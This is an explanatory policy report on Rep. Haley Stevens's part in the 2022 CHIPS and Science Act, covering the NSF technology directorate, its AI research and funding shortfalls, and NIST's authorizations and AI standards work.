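# Haley Stevens on the CHIPS and Science Act and federal AI research funding

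## Haley Stevens and the making of the 2022 Act

Haley Stevens is a Democrat who has represented part of suburban Detroit in the US House of Representatives since January 2019. The law most closely tied to her work there is the CHIPS and Science Act (the Act), which President Joe Biden signed on August 9, 2022. Half of the Act pays companies to make computer chips in the United States, and the other half sets programs and spending targets for federal science agencies. These include the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research mostly at universities, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. Both agencies work on artificial intelligence (AI), so the Act matters to AI research as well as chip manufacturing. Stevens chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NSF and NIST while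 Congress was writing the Act.

### Career and committee posts

Stevens came to science policy through the car industry. In 2009 Steven Rattner, the financier who led the Obama administration's auto task force, hired her to join its staff. The task force managed the federal rescue of General Motors and Chrysler. She later ran a manufacturing program in Louisville, Kentucky, and from 2014 to 2017 was a director at the Digital Manufacturing and Design Innovation Institute in Chicago, where she helped start an online training program. The institute belonged to Manufacturing USA, a network of federally backed institutes in which companies and universities develop manufacturing technology together.

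She has also called herself a "former NIST employee", but standard accounts of her career list no job there. The nearest link is the Chicago institute, since the office that coordinates Manufacturing USA is part of NIST, but a nonprofit ran the institute and the Defense Department provided its federal money. The phrase may refer to an earlier federal post that the biographies omit, but judging by the jobs they list, it overstates her connection to NIST.

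Haley Stevens ran for Congress partly because of research funding. In an interview with Athey (2022), *Wednesday Q+A with Haley Stevens*, she traced her candidacy to a magazine article about whether President Donald Trump's 2017 budget proposals would lose the country a generation of research. She won her seat in 2018, when Democrats took the House. Thomas (2019), in *House Science Committee Debuts New Leadership*, reported that the new majority gave all five subcommittee chairs on the House Science Committee to members new to the committee. Stevens got Research and Technology. She has been the subcommittee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party, since Republicans regained the House in January 2023.

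Mollman (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *Democrats turn on Haley Stevens after Mike Rogers endorsement* that Stevens narrowly lost the August 2026 Democratic Senate primary to Abdul El-Sayed, endorsed him, and then endorsed the Republican, Mike Rogers, two days before the November election. El-Sayed won, and Stevens will leave the House when her term ends in January 2027.

She seems to have kept the subcommittee post in the meantime. Solender (2026) reported in *Haley Stevens faces push for removal from House Dem caucus* that some House Democrats wanted her out of their caucus. But on December 1, 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao began his testimony at a subcommittee hearing on AI by thanking "Ranking Member Stevens" (Tao (2026), in *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao*). This is slightly short of proof, because it comes from a witness's prepared text rather than a roster.

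### Two halves, two kinds of money

Congress usually funds programs in two steps. An authorization is a law that creates a program and sets a spending target or ceiling for it. An appropriation is a law, usually annual, that provides the money. If Congress authorizes $100 million for a new laboratory next year, the laboratory has no money until an appropriation follows. Congress can then legally appropriate only $60 million, or nothing, which would leave the laboratory authorized but unfunded.

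The Act "provides funds" for chip production and "authorizes" the programs of the science agencies, according to Legilist, a website of legislative summaries. Division A, the chip half, appropriated $54.2 billion, so companies and agencies could count on the money without waiting for the next budget. It also created a tax credit worth 25 percent of a company's investment in a chip plant, and that credit needs no annual vote either.

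Stevens's office described the $54.2 billion as investment in domestic chip manufacturing, which was a slight overstatement. About $39 billion was for building and equipping plants, $11 billion was for chip research and development under the Commerce Department, and $1.5 billion went to a fund for wireless network equipment. Most of the rest was for defense uses and international projects, and $200 million over five years went to NSF for training chip workers.

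Division B, the research half, is much longer and nearly all authorization. It set funding targets of roughly $170 billion over five years for NSF, NIST, the Energy Department's Office of Science and some smaller programs. Many of its provisions involve AI. For example, it directs the Energy Department to study energy-efficient computing and data centers for AI, and to equip some of its chemistry and materials laboratories with AI tools. It provided no money for any of this work. *Rep. Stevens Secures Wins in the CHIPS and Science Act* (2022), from the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, presented the whole law as a historic federal investment in chips and science. That description was accurate for chips, but the investment in science still depended on later Congresses appropriating the money.

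### From separate science bills to one package

The House and Senate started with different approaches in 2021. The House Science Committee wrote separate bills for different agencies, including one for NSF, one for the Energy Department's science office, and Stevens's bill for NIST. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican, later counted more than a dozen, all of which had cleared the committee unanimously. On June 28, 2021, the full House passed the NSF bill 345 to 67 and the Energy Department bill 351 to 68. The Senate had already combined research, chip subsidies, trade and foreign policy in a single package, the US Innovation and Competition Act, which it passed 68 to 32 on June 8.

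After months of little progress, House Democratic leaders answered early in 2022 with their own package, the America COMPETES Act. It combined the Science Committee's bills with $52 billion for chips, $45 billion in grants and loans for supply chains, $3 billion for solar manufacturing, and long sections on trade and foreign affairs. The House passed it on February 4 by 222 to 210, with one Republican voting in favor.

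The House and Senate had rival texts, so they turned to a conference, in which appointed members, called conferees, negotiate a single version. The main public record of Stevens's part comes from the House debate that preceded the conference, on March 31, 2022. *Motion to Instruct Conferees on H.R. 4521, America COMPETES Act of 2022* (2022), in the Congressional Record, shows that she controlled the Democrats' thirty minutes. The full committee's chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, would ordinarily have done this, but she voted by proxy that day and was probably away.

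Lucas had moved to give the House conferees a nonbinding instruction to accept one section of the Senate bill. The section barred companies and people with ties to the Chinese military from receiving money through NSF, federal manufacturing programs or the bill's technology hubs. In his opening speech, he also attacked how the House bill was developed. He said the Speaker's office had written it "in a back room" with very little input from the committees, and that the "thoroughly vetted and bipartisan" science bills were now surrounded by unrelated partisan spending. Members had less than three days to read the text. They submitted more than 600 amendments, of which the Rules Committee allowed 261, and only three Republican amendments were debated separately.

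Stevens conceded half of this. "The ranking member is right," she said of the years of bipartisan work in the Science Committee. She described a bill written from the ground up after hearings with scientists, industry and universities, and thanked the staff who had drafted it late into the night. She did not mention the Speaker's office, the three days or the amendments. Four weeks later, Athey asked her how Democrats could keep the support of enough Republican senators. She pointed to the unanimous committee votes on the House science bills and added that the original Senate bill had passed with well over 60 votes. Both points are accurate, but neither is about how House leaders assembled COMPETES.

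Lucas had the better argument on process, and the vote counts are the best evidence. The NSF and Energy Department bills had each drawn around 350 votes on their own, while the package that absorbed them drew only one Republican vote. But Lucas did not object to the science. He said twice that he wanted the committee's bills to be the core of the final law, so he and Stevens wanted nearly the same thing on the research half.

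She gave no view on the China provision itself, calling it a negotiation for the conference to pursue. When the presiding officer judged that the ayes had won the voice vote, Stevens demanded a recorded vote. The motion carried 351 to 74, and she voted against it. The final law included a rule of this sort. Legilist describes a ban on Energy Department research support for any "entity of concern" and says the department may waive the ban in the national interest.

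In the debate, Stevens spoke about chips, supply chains, the technical workforce, and NIST's help for small and midsize manufacturers. She never mentioned AI, but Lucas listed it with quantum science and advanced manufacturing as technologies of the future. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, also mentioned AI and thought a data-sharing service in the House bill would help machine learning.

### The conference and the narrower bill

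Stevens became one of 81 House conferees, which she told Athey was the honor of a lifetime. She promised to "fight very hard" for the House bill's measures to widen access to science careers, which the Senate bill lacked. She argued that the country was leaving talent behind by region and by demographic group.

By the first meeting, on May 12, speed had become Stevens's main concern. In *Conference Kickoff Meeting*, Stevens (2022) told the other conferees that her top priority was "to get this done" and asked for a finished law by Independence Day. Her district is in the heartland of the auto industry, and the chip shortage was hurting its small manufacturers as well as the big carmakers. She set no conditions and named nothing that she would refuse to give up. Even about her own NIST bill, she said only that she supported its "spirit", which left room for the text to change.

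Congress had not passed a law by July 4, and the conference never agreed on a text. At the end of June, the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, threatened to end cooperation on the legislation if Democrats pressed ahead with a separate tax and spending bill. Senate leaders then took the parts with the widest support, the chip money and the research titles, and attached them to an unrelated House bill. They dropped the $45 billion for supply chains, the solar money, and the trade and foreign-affairs sections. The Senate passed the result on July 27 by 64 to 33. The House followed the next day by 243 to 187, with Stevens and 24 Republicans voting in favor.

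Lucas voted no, although the bill was now close to the one he had asked for in March. He objected to the hurried process and to the deal on a tax and spending bill that Senate Democrats had announced the evening before. In her prepared remarks (House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Urges Support of the CHIPS and Science Act* (2022)), Johnson thanked Lucas for his partnership and traced bipartisan provisions of Division B to the Science Committee. She admitted that the package lacked some things she had wanted. Some of the access measures that Stevens had promised to fight for stayed in the bill, including a requirement that the Commerce Department work to bring minority-owned, veteran-owned and women-owned businesses into the chip program.

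It is hard to establish how much of the outcome was due to Stevens. Her office called her "a key voice" in the talks between parties and chambers, which may well be true. Athey, an outside reporter, also credited her with a major role in putting together several parts of the House bill. But the formal conference produced no report, and leaders, committee members and staff did the final bargaining in private. Readers can check only the bills she introduced, the subcommittee she ran, the debate she managed and the votes she cast.

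### Which parts she wrote

On the day of the House vote, Stevens's office claimed authorship of three bills inside the Act, and some of those claims are stronger than others. A bill's sponsor introduces it and is usually its main author, while a cosponsor signs on in support and may not have written any of it.

The best of them concerns the NIST for the Future Act, which Stevens sponsored in 2021 to renew the agency's programs. The second title of Division B has almost the same name and renews NIST's authorization through fiscal year 2027. The enacted wording came out of a year of negotiation, so not every clause should be credited to her, but this part of the law clearly derives from her bill.

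Her office also listed the CHIPPING IN Act, a bill to enlarge and diversify the chip workforce. The 2022 Act supports microelectronics training through NSF, but this shared subject is weaker evidence than a shared title, because several members of both parties were pushing chip-training programs at the time. Her office's last claim is to a bill expanding the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST program of state centers that advise small and medium-sized manufacturers. The 2022 Act expands the program, but her office gave neither a title nor a number for the bill, so it is difficult to compare with the enacted text.

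Others wrote the chip subsidies. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, reminded the House in the March debate that he had introduced the CHIPS for America Act. By her own account, Stevens contributed by leading 29 Democrats and 29 Republicans in endorsing it. Johnson sponsored the House's NSF bill, and Stevens cosponsored it with Lucas and Michael Waltz of Florida, then the subcommittee's senior Republican. Her office described her role in this part of the law more carefully, crediting her with provisions that she "helped usher" through the Science Committee.

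## The NSF technology directorate and its AI research

The NSF for the Future Act, a bill Stevens cosponsored in 2021, proposed a new NSF directorate, the first in more than 30 years. Directorates are NSF's main divisions, and most cover a field of science, such as biology or engineering. Members of both chambers generally agreed that NSF should support more use-inspired research, which seeks new knowledge with a practical problem in mind. They disagreed about which problems the new directorate should work on and how much money it should get.

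### Strategic technologies or problems at home

The plan began in the Senate in 2019, when Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, suggested spending $100 billion over five years to give NSF a larger role in technology. According to the American Institute of Physics article *CHIPS and Science Act Enshrines Policy for New NSF Technology Directorate* (2022), senators were thinking mainly of competition with China and wanted research tied to a list of strategic technologies. House members wanted the directorate to address broad social and economic needs, and they wanted to protect the fundamental research that NSF already funded.

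Stevens argued the House position in three opening statements in the spring of 2021. In *Chairwoman Stevens Opening Statement for Hearing on NSF and Advancing Research* (2021), she said technology was "not the singular focus" of the House's version, called the Directorate for Science and Engineering Solutions. NSF would work with universities, companies, civic groups and local governments to find problems that research could help solve. She mentioned AI only as one of the fields that could gain from the 20 percent increase Biden had proposed for NSF's budget. A week later, in *Chairwoman Stevens Opening Statement for Second Hearing on NSF and Advancing Research* (2021), she noted that many people cited China's research spending as the reason to act, but said she was "focused on solving problems here at home".

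She was most cautious on May 13, when the subcommittee met to amend and vote on the bill. "Our top priority should be to do no harm," Stevens (2021) said in *Chairwoman Stevens Opening Statement for Subcommittee Markup*. NSF is the only federal agency that funds fundamental research in every scientific discipline, so no other agency could easily replace grants that it stopped making. She warned that the country's capacity to innovate would "dry up" without a flow of fundamental research. Cutting basic grants to pay for the new directorate would eventually leave fewer discoveries to apply.

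Stevens still called the directorate necessary, and said that a bigger budget alone would not be enough to prepare NSF for the future. But her position depended on NSF's budget growing. The House bill proposed to double it in five years, which would have let the directorate expand without taking money from other parts of NSF. With a flat budget, NSF would have to choose between expanding the directorate and maintaining its other programs.

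NSF set up the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) in early 2022, with the approval of congressional appropriators. The Act wrote TIP into law that August. Negotiators settled the dispute over its purpose largely by accepting both sides' lists.

### How TIP works

Congress gave TIP three missions. The first is to support use-inspired research and "translational" research, which turns results into usable products. The other two are to speed up the development of important technologies and to help train more American scientists, engineers and technicians.

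The Act limits TIP to ten "key technology focus areas" at a time. The initial list, which came largely from the Senate, begins with AI, machine learning and autonomy. The other nine are:

- advanced computing and semiconductors
- quantum information science
- robotics and advanced manufacturing
- disaster prevention
- advanced communications
- biotechnology
- data storage and cybersecurity
- advanced energy
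- advanced materials

TIP must also address up to five national challenges, adapted from a House list. They are national security, manufacturing productivity, workforce skills, climate change, and unequal access to education and other services.

Each year the NSF director must review both lists and update them as necessary, in coordination with an interagency group and the National Science Board, which governs NSF. Widder (2026) reported in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the White House fired the entire board in April 2026 and that its seats were still empty in September. NSF had also gone sixteen months with only an acting director.

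Most of TIP's larger programs pay for partnerships instead of single research projects. A Regional Innovation Engine is a coalition of universities, companies and other organizations that tries to build an industry in one part of the country through research and training. A Translation Accelerator brings together at least two kinds of organization, such as a university and a company, to develop and commercialize a technology. Its nonfederal partners must cover at least a quarter of the cost. Congress set a combined target of $6.5 billion over five years for Engines and Accelerators. TIP also funds test beds where researchers can try out new hardware and software. These test beds may include chip fabrication facilities or computing systems.

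### Where AI enters

As a key technology focus area, AI qualifies for Engines, Accelerators, scholarships and fellowships, and a separate program of research and development awards. Before making one of those awards, NSF must assess a project's novelty and risk and any "ethical, societal, safety, and security implications". For an AI project, these could include misuse of the finished system. Stevens promoted a similar idea in 2021, telling the subcommittee that the House bill would ensure that researchers think through the effects of their work on society.

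NSF's duty is modest, since it must assess the implications but still decides for itself whether to make the award. Congress also set a target of only $1 billion over five years for these awards, about 6 percent of TIP's total. The U.S. Code's *Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation* (2023) has a separate section on ethical, legal and societal considerations for the directorate, so the subject extends beyond that one program.

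NSF's National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes are a good example of what "use-inspired" means in AI. In its call for proposals, NSF required work on practical problems to add to the understanding of AI itself, not just apply known techniques. TIP has its own AI projects, including a program that uses AI to design proteins and enzymes. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) also proposed AI test beds, where researchers could develop and evaluate systems in secure, realistic settings.

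But TIP is not the main source of NSF's AI money. For fiscal 2027, the agency requested $655 million for AI across all its directorates and $350 million for everything TIP does, so at least $305 million of the AI money would go to work outside TIP.

The Trump administration has tried to preserve this AI spending while cutting most of NSF's other spending. For fiscal 2026 it requested 3 percent more for AI than NSF had planned to spend in 2024. It requested 65 percent less for the directorate that covers computer science, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). AI's share of the agency's budget would have risen from about 7 percent to 17 percent, almost entirely because the rest of the budget would have shrunk. This is close to what Stevens warned against in 2021, since AI researchers also rely on work in mathematics, statistics and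 computer science that NSF may not count as AI.

NSF has also lost ground to the Energy Department, which Widder says the White House put at the center of the Genesis Mission, its main program for using AI in science. Stevens has tried to get the two agencies to work together more. Her DOE and NSF Interagency Research Act would promote joint research, and the House passed it for the second time in March 2025. In her office's *Rep. Haley Stevens (D-MI) Passes 2 Bipartisan Bills Through the U.S. House* (2025), she asked the Senate to take up the bill quickly and said it would help develop new technologies, secure supply chains and train scientists.

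### Chip workers and overlooked regions

Stevens's CHIPPING IN Act dealt with a narrower problem, the shortage of people trained to design and make chips. She introduced it on June 28, 2022, with Dan Kildee, a Michigan Democrat, and two Republicans. House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Committee Members Introduce Bill* (2022) explains that NSF would have paid colleges and nonprofits to improve their microelectronics teaching and job training. It would also have funded research traineeships for master's and doctoral students, with priority for proposals led by historically Black colleges, tribal colleges and other minority-serving institutions. A national network would have helped colleges share facilities and teaching methods.

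TIP now leads a very similar network, the National Network for Microelectronics Education, which is supported by the Act's $200 million for training chip workers. The close match is better evidence than the shared subject alone that her bill became part of the Act. It isn't conclusive, because she introduced the bill only a month before the final votes and the negotiators may already have had similar language. The Act itself funded this work, an advantage that most of NSF's other new programs lacked.

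The priority for minority-serving institutions reflects her argument as a conferee that the country was leaving talent behind. NSF applied the same reasoning to places with the Engines, choosing regions that had largely missed the technology boom of the past two decades. The first group includes a semiconductor project in central Florida and a regenerative medicine project around Winston-Salem, North Carolina. Each Engine received an initial $15 million and could receive up to $160 million over ten years if Congress provides the money.

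NSF says its first $135 million for nine Engines drew more than $1.5 billion in matching commitments from companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments. That is a good sign of local interest, but commitments are only promises to spend. The harder test is whether these regions gain new industries and jobs they would not otherwise have had.

### How much Congress authorized

The Senate's 2021 bill proposed $29 billion over five years for the new directorate. The House proposed about $13 billion, along with increases for NSF's existing programs. The final target of $16.3 billion was much closer to the House's figure, but the act kept most of the Senate's list of technologies.

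NSF's *About the "CHIPS and Science Act"* gives a larger figure, $20 billion for TIP's initiatives, probably because NSF also counted scholarships and fellowships. The Congressional Research Service lists yearly targets for TIP of $1.5 billion, $3.35 billion, $3.55 billion, $3.8 billion and $4.1 billion, which add up to $16.3 billion. It separately lists $4 billion for scholarships and fellowships in the key technology areas. The part of the law that governs TIP includes these awards, but their money is in NSF's education account. The two amounts total $20.3 billion.

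The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thinks even the larger figure was too small. ITIF's *Congress Should Fully Fund NSF’s TIP Directorate to Make America More Competitive* (2025) blames "intense university lobbying" for funding without conditions. An earlier bill, the Endless Frontier Act, would have given TIP about two-thirds of NSF's new money. ITIF says the final Act gave TIP only a quarter.

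These fractions aren't comparable, because two-thirds is a share of the new money and a quarter is a share of NSF's whole authorized budget. NSF was getting $8.8 billion a year in 2022, which would have come to $44 billion over five years without any increase. The Act authorized $81 billion, so about $37 billion was new. TIP's $16.3 billion equals 44 percent of the new money, or 55 percent with the scholarships and fellowships. TIP's share did shrink in the negotiations, but by much less than ITIF's comparison suggests.

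ITIF's larger complaint is that NSF has long rewarded academic publications over useful technology. It likes TIP because the directorate brings companies into research from the start. The claim about lobbying is plausible, since universities did have an interest in protecting ordinary grants. But Stevens had a reason to protect them independent of what universities wanted, and NSF had evidence of unmet need. At a May 2024 hearing, NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan said the agency funded about a quarter of the more than 40,000 proposals it received, while at least 35 percent deserved funding (Kuo (2024), *Congress Hears from NSF Director on Its Priorities for FY 2025*). At those rates, NSF was turning away at least 4,000 proposals a year that deserved funding.

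### How much Congress provided

TIP's funding fell short of its targets immediately. Congress had authorized $1.5 billion for fiscal 2023, but the Biden administration requested only $880 million, and TIP received about $664 million, or 44 percent of the authorized amount. The $664 million is calculated from the *National Science Foundation* chapter of the President's 2025 Budget, where the administration described a $900 million request as an increase of $236 million over 2023. TIP still received more than the $450 million that NSF had budgeted for it in 2022, mostly for programs transferred from other parts of the agency.

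The gap then widened, as the table shows in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | NSF authorized | NSF received | TIP authorized | TIP received |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 1.50 | 0.66 |
| 2024 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 3.35 | 0.62 |
| 2025 | 16.7 | 8.8 | 3.55 | 0.62 |
| 2026 | 17.8 | 8.75 | 3.80 | no separate figure |
| 2027 | 18.9 | undecided | 4.10 | undecided |

The 2025 figures come from the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). Congress appropriated $9.06 billion for NSF that year, but Trump canceled $234 million of it meant for building research facilities.

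Congress authorized about $62 billion for NSF from 2023 to 2026, but the agency received about $36.5 billion. In 2024, NSF got 58 percent of its authorized amount, while its technology directorate (TIP) got 18 percent. ITIF's headline figure of $410 million for TIP is too low because it counts only supplemental money. ITIF's own text gives TIP's total funding as $2.1 billion by mid-2025.

Like TIP, NSF's basic research programs did poorly. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, calculated that the purchasing power of NSF's core research programs fell by more than $300 million between 2021 and 2023. TIP was growing over the same period, but inflation and tight budgets also reduced those programs' purchasing power, so the figure doesn't show that TIP caused the loss. At the 2024 hearing, Zoe Lofgren of California, the full committee's senior Democrat, said that she did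 not want TIP to grow at the expense of the rest of NSF. Stevens had the same worry in 2021, but by 2024 NSF's budget was shrinking.

Stevens put more emphasis on the money Congress had not provided. She reminded the hearing that Congress had authorized both TIP and a doubling of research funding while she chaired the subcommittee, and said the country needed to back its commitments with money. She was right about the gap, but Congress had also authorized large increases for NSF in 2002, 2007 and 2010 and failed each time to provide the full amounts.

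### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested $3.9 billion for NSF, a 57 percent cut, and $350 million for TIP, a 43 percent cut from 2024. NSF began canceling grants and dismissing staff before Congress voted on that budget. ITIF reported in 2025 that TIP's workforce had shrunk by 45 percent.

On May 15, 2025, Stevens and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, led an hour of House floor speeches by Democrats on science cuts. Her office said in *Michigan Congresswoman Haley Stevens Leads Special Order Hour on Science Cuts* (2025) that NSF had terminated more than $1 billion in research and education grants, and it accused the administration of politicizing the expert review of proposals. Stevens said Trump's policies were "setting Michigan up to lose".

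Stevens's office's best argument against the claim that NSF was bloated was that more than 94 percent of its budget went out as grants, awards and scholarships, so even deep staff cuts could save little. The budget tables support this. NSF's operations account was $448 million in 2025, about 5 percent of the total.

Congress rejected most of the proposed 2026 cut and gave NSF $8.75 billion, less than half the amount the Act authorized. Widder calculated that, adjusted for inflation, this was almost exactly what NSF had received in 2006.

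Lawmakers also tried to protect each NSF directorate by directing, in the final 2026 appropriations bill, that none should lose more than 5 percent from its 2024 level (Eos, 2026). For TIP, that implies at least about $587 million. In June, however, Eos reported that NSF was cutting basic science programs while expanding X-Labs, a program that Congress had not funded in the 2026 budget and that makes awards outside the ordinary grant system. One critic it quoted said NSF appeared to be defying the directive. If so, NSF was doing what Stevens had warned against in 2021, taking money from existing research to pay for a new kind.

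For fiscal 2027, the last year the Act covers, the administration has again requested about $4 billion for NSF and $350 million for TIP. It would also close the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, which, unlike TIP, is not established by law. So the Act may have helped TIP survive, though it has not secured TIP's budget. Widder says NSF would fund 7 percent of proposals under this request, down from 19 percent.

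Congress looks likely to refuse again, but the House and Senate proposals differ widely. House appropriators backed $7 billion in the spring, a 20 percent cut from 2026, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies. The Senate's draft, released on November 12, has $8.8 billion, which is slightly more than this year but less than half of the $18.9 billion that the Act authorized for 2027. The deadline for a decision is December 11, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026).

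## NIST's authorizations and its work on AI standards

NIST develops ways to measure AI, while NSF funds the research to develop it. Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. NIST's laboratories now develop tests, reference data and definitions for fields ranging from building materials to cybersecurity. NIST can't license an AI system, order a company to change one or fine a company that refuses.

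Words such as "accurate" and "robust" mean little in AI until people agree on how to test for them. A buyer can compare two companies' facial recognition programs only if both have processed the same images and their mistakes have been counted in the same way. NIST runs such comparisons, and the Act requires it to test biometric systems regularly, check them for bias and publish the results for a general audience. A company may lose customers after a bad result, but NIST can't take its product off the market.

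Technical standards are mostly voluntary. Industry bodies write them, companies choose whether to adopt them, and NIST contributes research and coordinates the government's part. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future Act of 2021* (2022), its report on Stevens's bill, the House Science Committee called this system good for American competitiveness and said any effort to disrupt it would be harmful.

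### From Stevens's bill to the Act

Stevens introduced the NIST for the Future Act, H.R. 4609, on July 21, 2021, with Johnson, Lucas and Waltz. Congress was then preparing a large competitiveness package, and she said it "must not overlook this essential agency", according to House Science Committee Republicans. Congress had last renewed all of NIST's programs together in 2010. Since then it had given the agency many new duties but only modest funding increases. About 60 percent of NIST's facilities were in poor to critical condition, and the agency had put off more than $800 million of maintenance.

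Six days later the full committee amended the bill, adopting every change by voice vote. Stevens's amendment updated NIST's hiring powers and added a pilot program of extra awards for MEP centers. The pilot program is also in the Act.

The Act's NIST title covers most of the same subjects as her bill, often in the same words. It leaves out one section that matters for AI, the forensic science section that Johnson added to the House bill. That section would have required standards for checking the authenticity of digital evidence, including deepfakes. The committee returned to the problem in June 2026, when it approved a separate bill on tracing the origin of digital content.

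The larger difference is in funding. The table compares the amounts, in millions of dollars, in the bill and in section 10211 of the Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 117-167*, 2023).

| Fiscal year | H.R. 4609, total | Act, total | Act, laboratories | Act, manufacturing programs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 1,519 | 1,551 | 979 | 372 |
| 2024 | 1,596 | 1,652 | 1,048 | 404 |
| 2025 | 1,678 | 2,040 | 1,121 | 719 |
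| 2026 | 1,765 | 2,158 | 1,199 | 759 |
| 2027 | none | 2,283 | 1,283 | 800 |

Each total also includes $200 million for buildings, and the Act's totals for the five years add up to about $9.7 billion. For 2023 to 2026, the Act's figures for the laboratories, which do the AI work, are the same as those Stevens originally proposed. Negotiators put almost everything they added for those years into MEP and Manufacturing USA, raising their combined target for 2026 from $366 million to $759 million.

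### What the Act says about AI

Section 10232 is less than a page long. AGORA's *Research and Development, Competition, and Innovation Act, Title II* (2022), part of an archive of AI laws, has the full text. It tells NIST to "continue to support" AI and data science by:

- expanding its scientific staff and research facilities
- supporting measurement research for chips and other hardware designed for AI
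- supporting technical standards and guidelines for "safe and trustworthy" AI
- creating a framework for managing AI risks
- publishing cybersecurity tools, encryption methods and best practices for AI

The section lists qualities the standards might improve, including accuracy, explainability, privacy, security and the reduction of harmful bias. It also allows NIST to set up test beds where researchers can look for weaknesses in AI systems, for example by altering images of road signs to see when a driving system misreads them.

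The word "continue" is accurate because much of this was already law. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had directed NIST to support standards for trustworthy AI, methods of testing for bias, and a framework for reducing risk. It had also allowed NIST to support research on AI hardware and security. These provisions are in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, where the editors' notes record only one change made in 2022, the addition of test beds.

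Section 10232 worded some of NIST's older options more firmly. Under the 2020 law, NIST "may" support hardware research, while the 2022 section lists this among the things NIST "shall" do. A neighboring section, also from Stevens's bill, requires research on using AI to defend computer networks. The test beds are the clearest addition, but they are optional and came from an amendment by Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat. Stevens sponsored the bill that carried these provisions into the Act, but she did not begin NIST's work on AI.

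Section 10232 set no spending target for AI either. The 2020 law set annual targets that rose from $64 million in fiscal 2021 to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025. The 2022 Act renumbered the paragraph containing those targets but did not extend them, so they ended with fiscal 2025 and NIST's general AI program now has no target of its own.

### The risk framework, from law to result

The AI Risk Management Framework is the best-known product of these laws. Congress first ordered it in the 2020 law, not in the CHIPS and Science Act. The 2020 law took effect on January 1, 2021, and gave NIST two years to work with companies and other agencies on a voluntary framework. The framework was to include common definitions of qualities such as safety, fairness and transparency, and methods for assessing systems and reducing their risks. The law barred NIST from requiring particular products.

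NIST began asking for public comments in July 2021, the month Stevens introduced her bill, and issued a first draft in March 2022. The work was therefore well under way when the Act directed NIST to create a framework. NIST released the finished version on January 26, 2023, less than four weeks after the two-year mark.

The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a bank wants to use AI to screen loan applications. It would decide who is responsible for the system (govern) and identify whom the system could harm, such as applicants it wrongly rejects (map). The bank would then test how often those errors occur and whom they affect (measure), and decide whether to fix, restrict or abandon the system (manage).

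The framework sets no maximum error rate, and the bank decides how much risk to accept. The bank doesn't have to tell NIST what it found, or even that it used the framework. NIST did what Congress asked, but nobody can say with much confidence how many AI systems are safer as a result.

NIST's framework is voluntary, but other lawmakers can give it legal weight. A Texas law passed in 2025, for example, gives companies a possible defense if they substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI. The framework's contents can also change with the administration. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. But the 2020 law still requires the framework to define fairness and bias, so NIST would need Congress's permission to drop them entirely.

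### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST in 2023 to study and test advanced models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and put more emphasis on national security and competitiveness. CAISI now works more directly with leading AI developers than any other part of NIST, though the Act does not provide for it. Developers give it access to their models through voluntary agreements.

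Because no law established the center, a later administration could close it without asking Congress. MeriTalk reported that four senators, two from each party, introduced a bill in February 2026 to write CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved its own version on June 25, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

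The House bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026, roughly 1 percent of NIST's laboratory budget. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He withdrew the proposal after the committee chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, promised to work on the figure later. The committee still added work, including standards for AI agents and an assessment of trends in AI systems that carry out AI research.

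This was one of ten AI bills that the House Science Committee approved that day. Others would have NIST develop guidelines for federal data used in AI training, templates for documenting models, and a program for reporting flaws, all voluntary. The committee published vote totals without names. Eight bills passed unanimously, and two drew a single no vote each. Roll Call attributed those votes to two Republicans, Mike Kennedy of Utah and Daniel Webster of Florida. Stevens therefore voted against none of the ten, though the totals don't show whether she was present to vote for them.

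Democrat Zoe Lofgren welcomed the ten bills in her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage*, but said that Republicans had defeated or kept out proposals on data centers, community colleges and young people's exposure to AI. Any of the bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in January 2027 will lapse.

### A private foundation for NIST

Stevens's main NIST proposal since 2022 has been the Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act. It would create a nonprofit Foundation for Standards and Metrology to raise private money for NIST's work, help bring its inventions to market, and support training and recruitment. Several other science agencies, including the National Institutes of Health, already have such foundations.

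The Science Committee approved the first version by voice vote in June 2024 (Axios, *Catch me up*, 2024), but it did not become law. Stevens and Obernolte reintroduced the bill on April 1, 2025, and two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Stevens said it would speed up the commercial use of technology and support NIST's staff (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Rep. Haley Stevens (D-MI) Introduces Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Help NIST Lead*, 2025). The bill seems to have stalled since, and it was not among the ten bills in June 2026.

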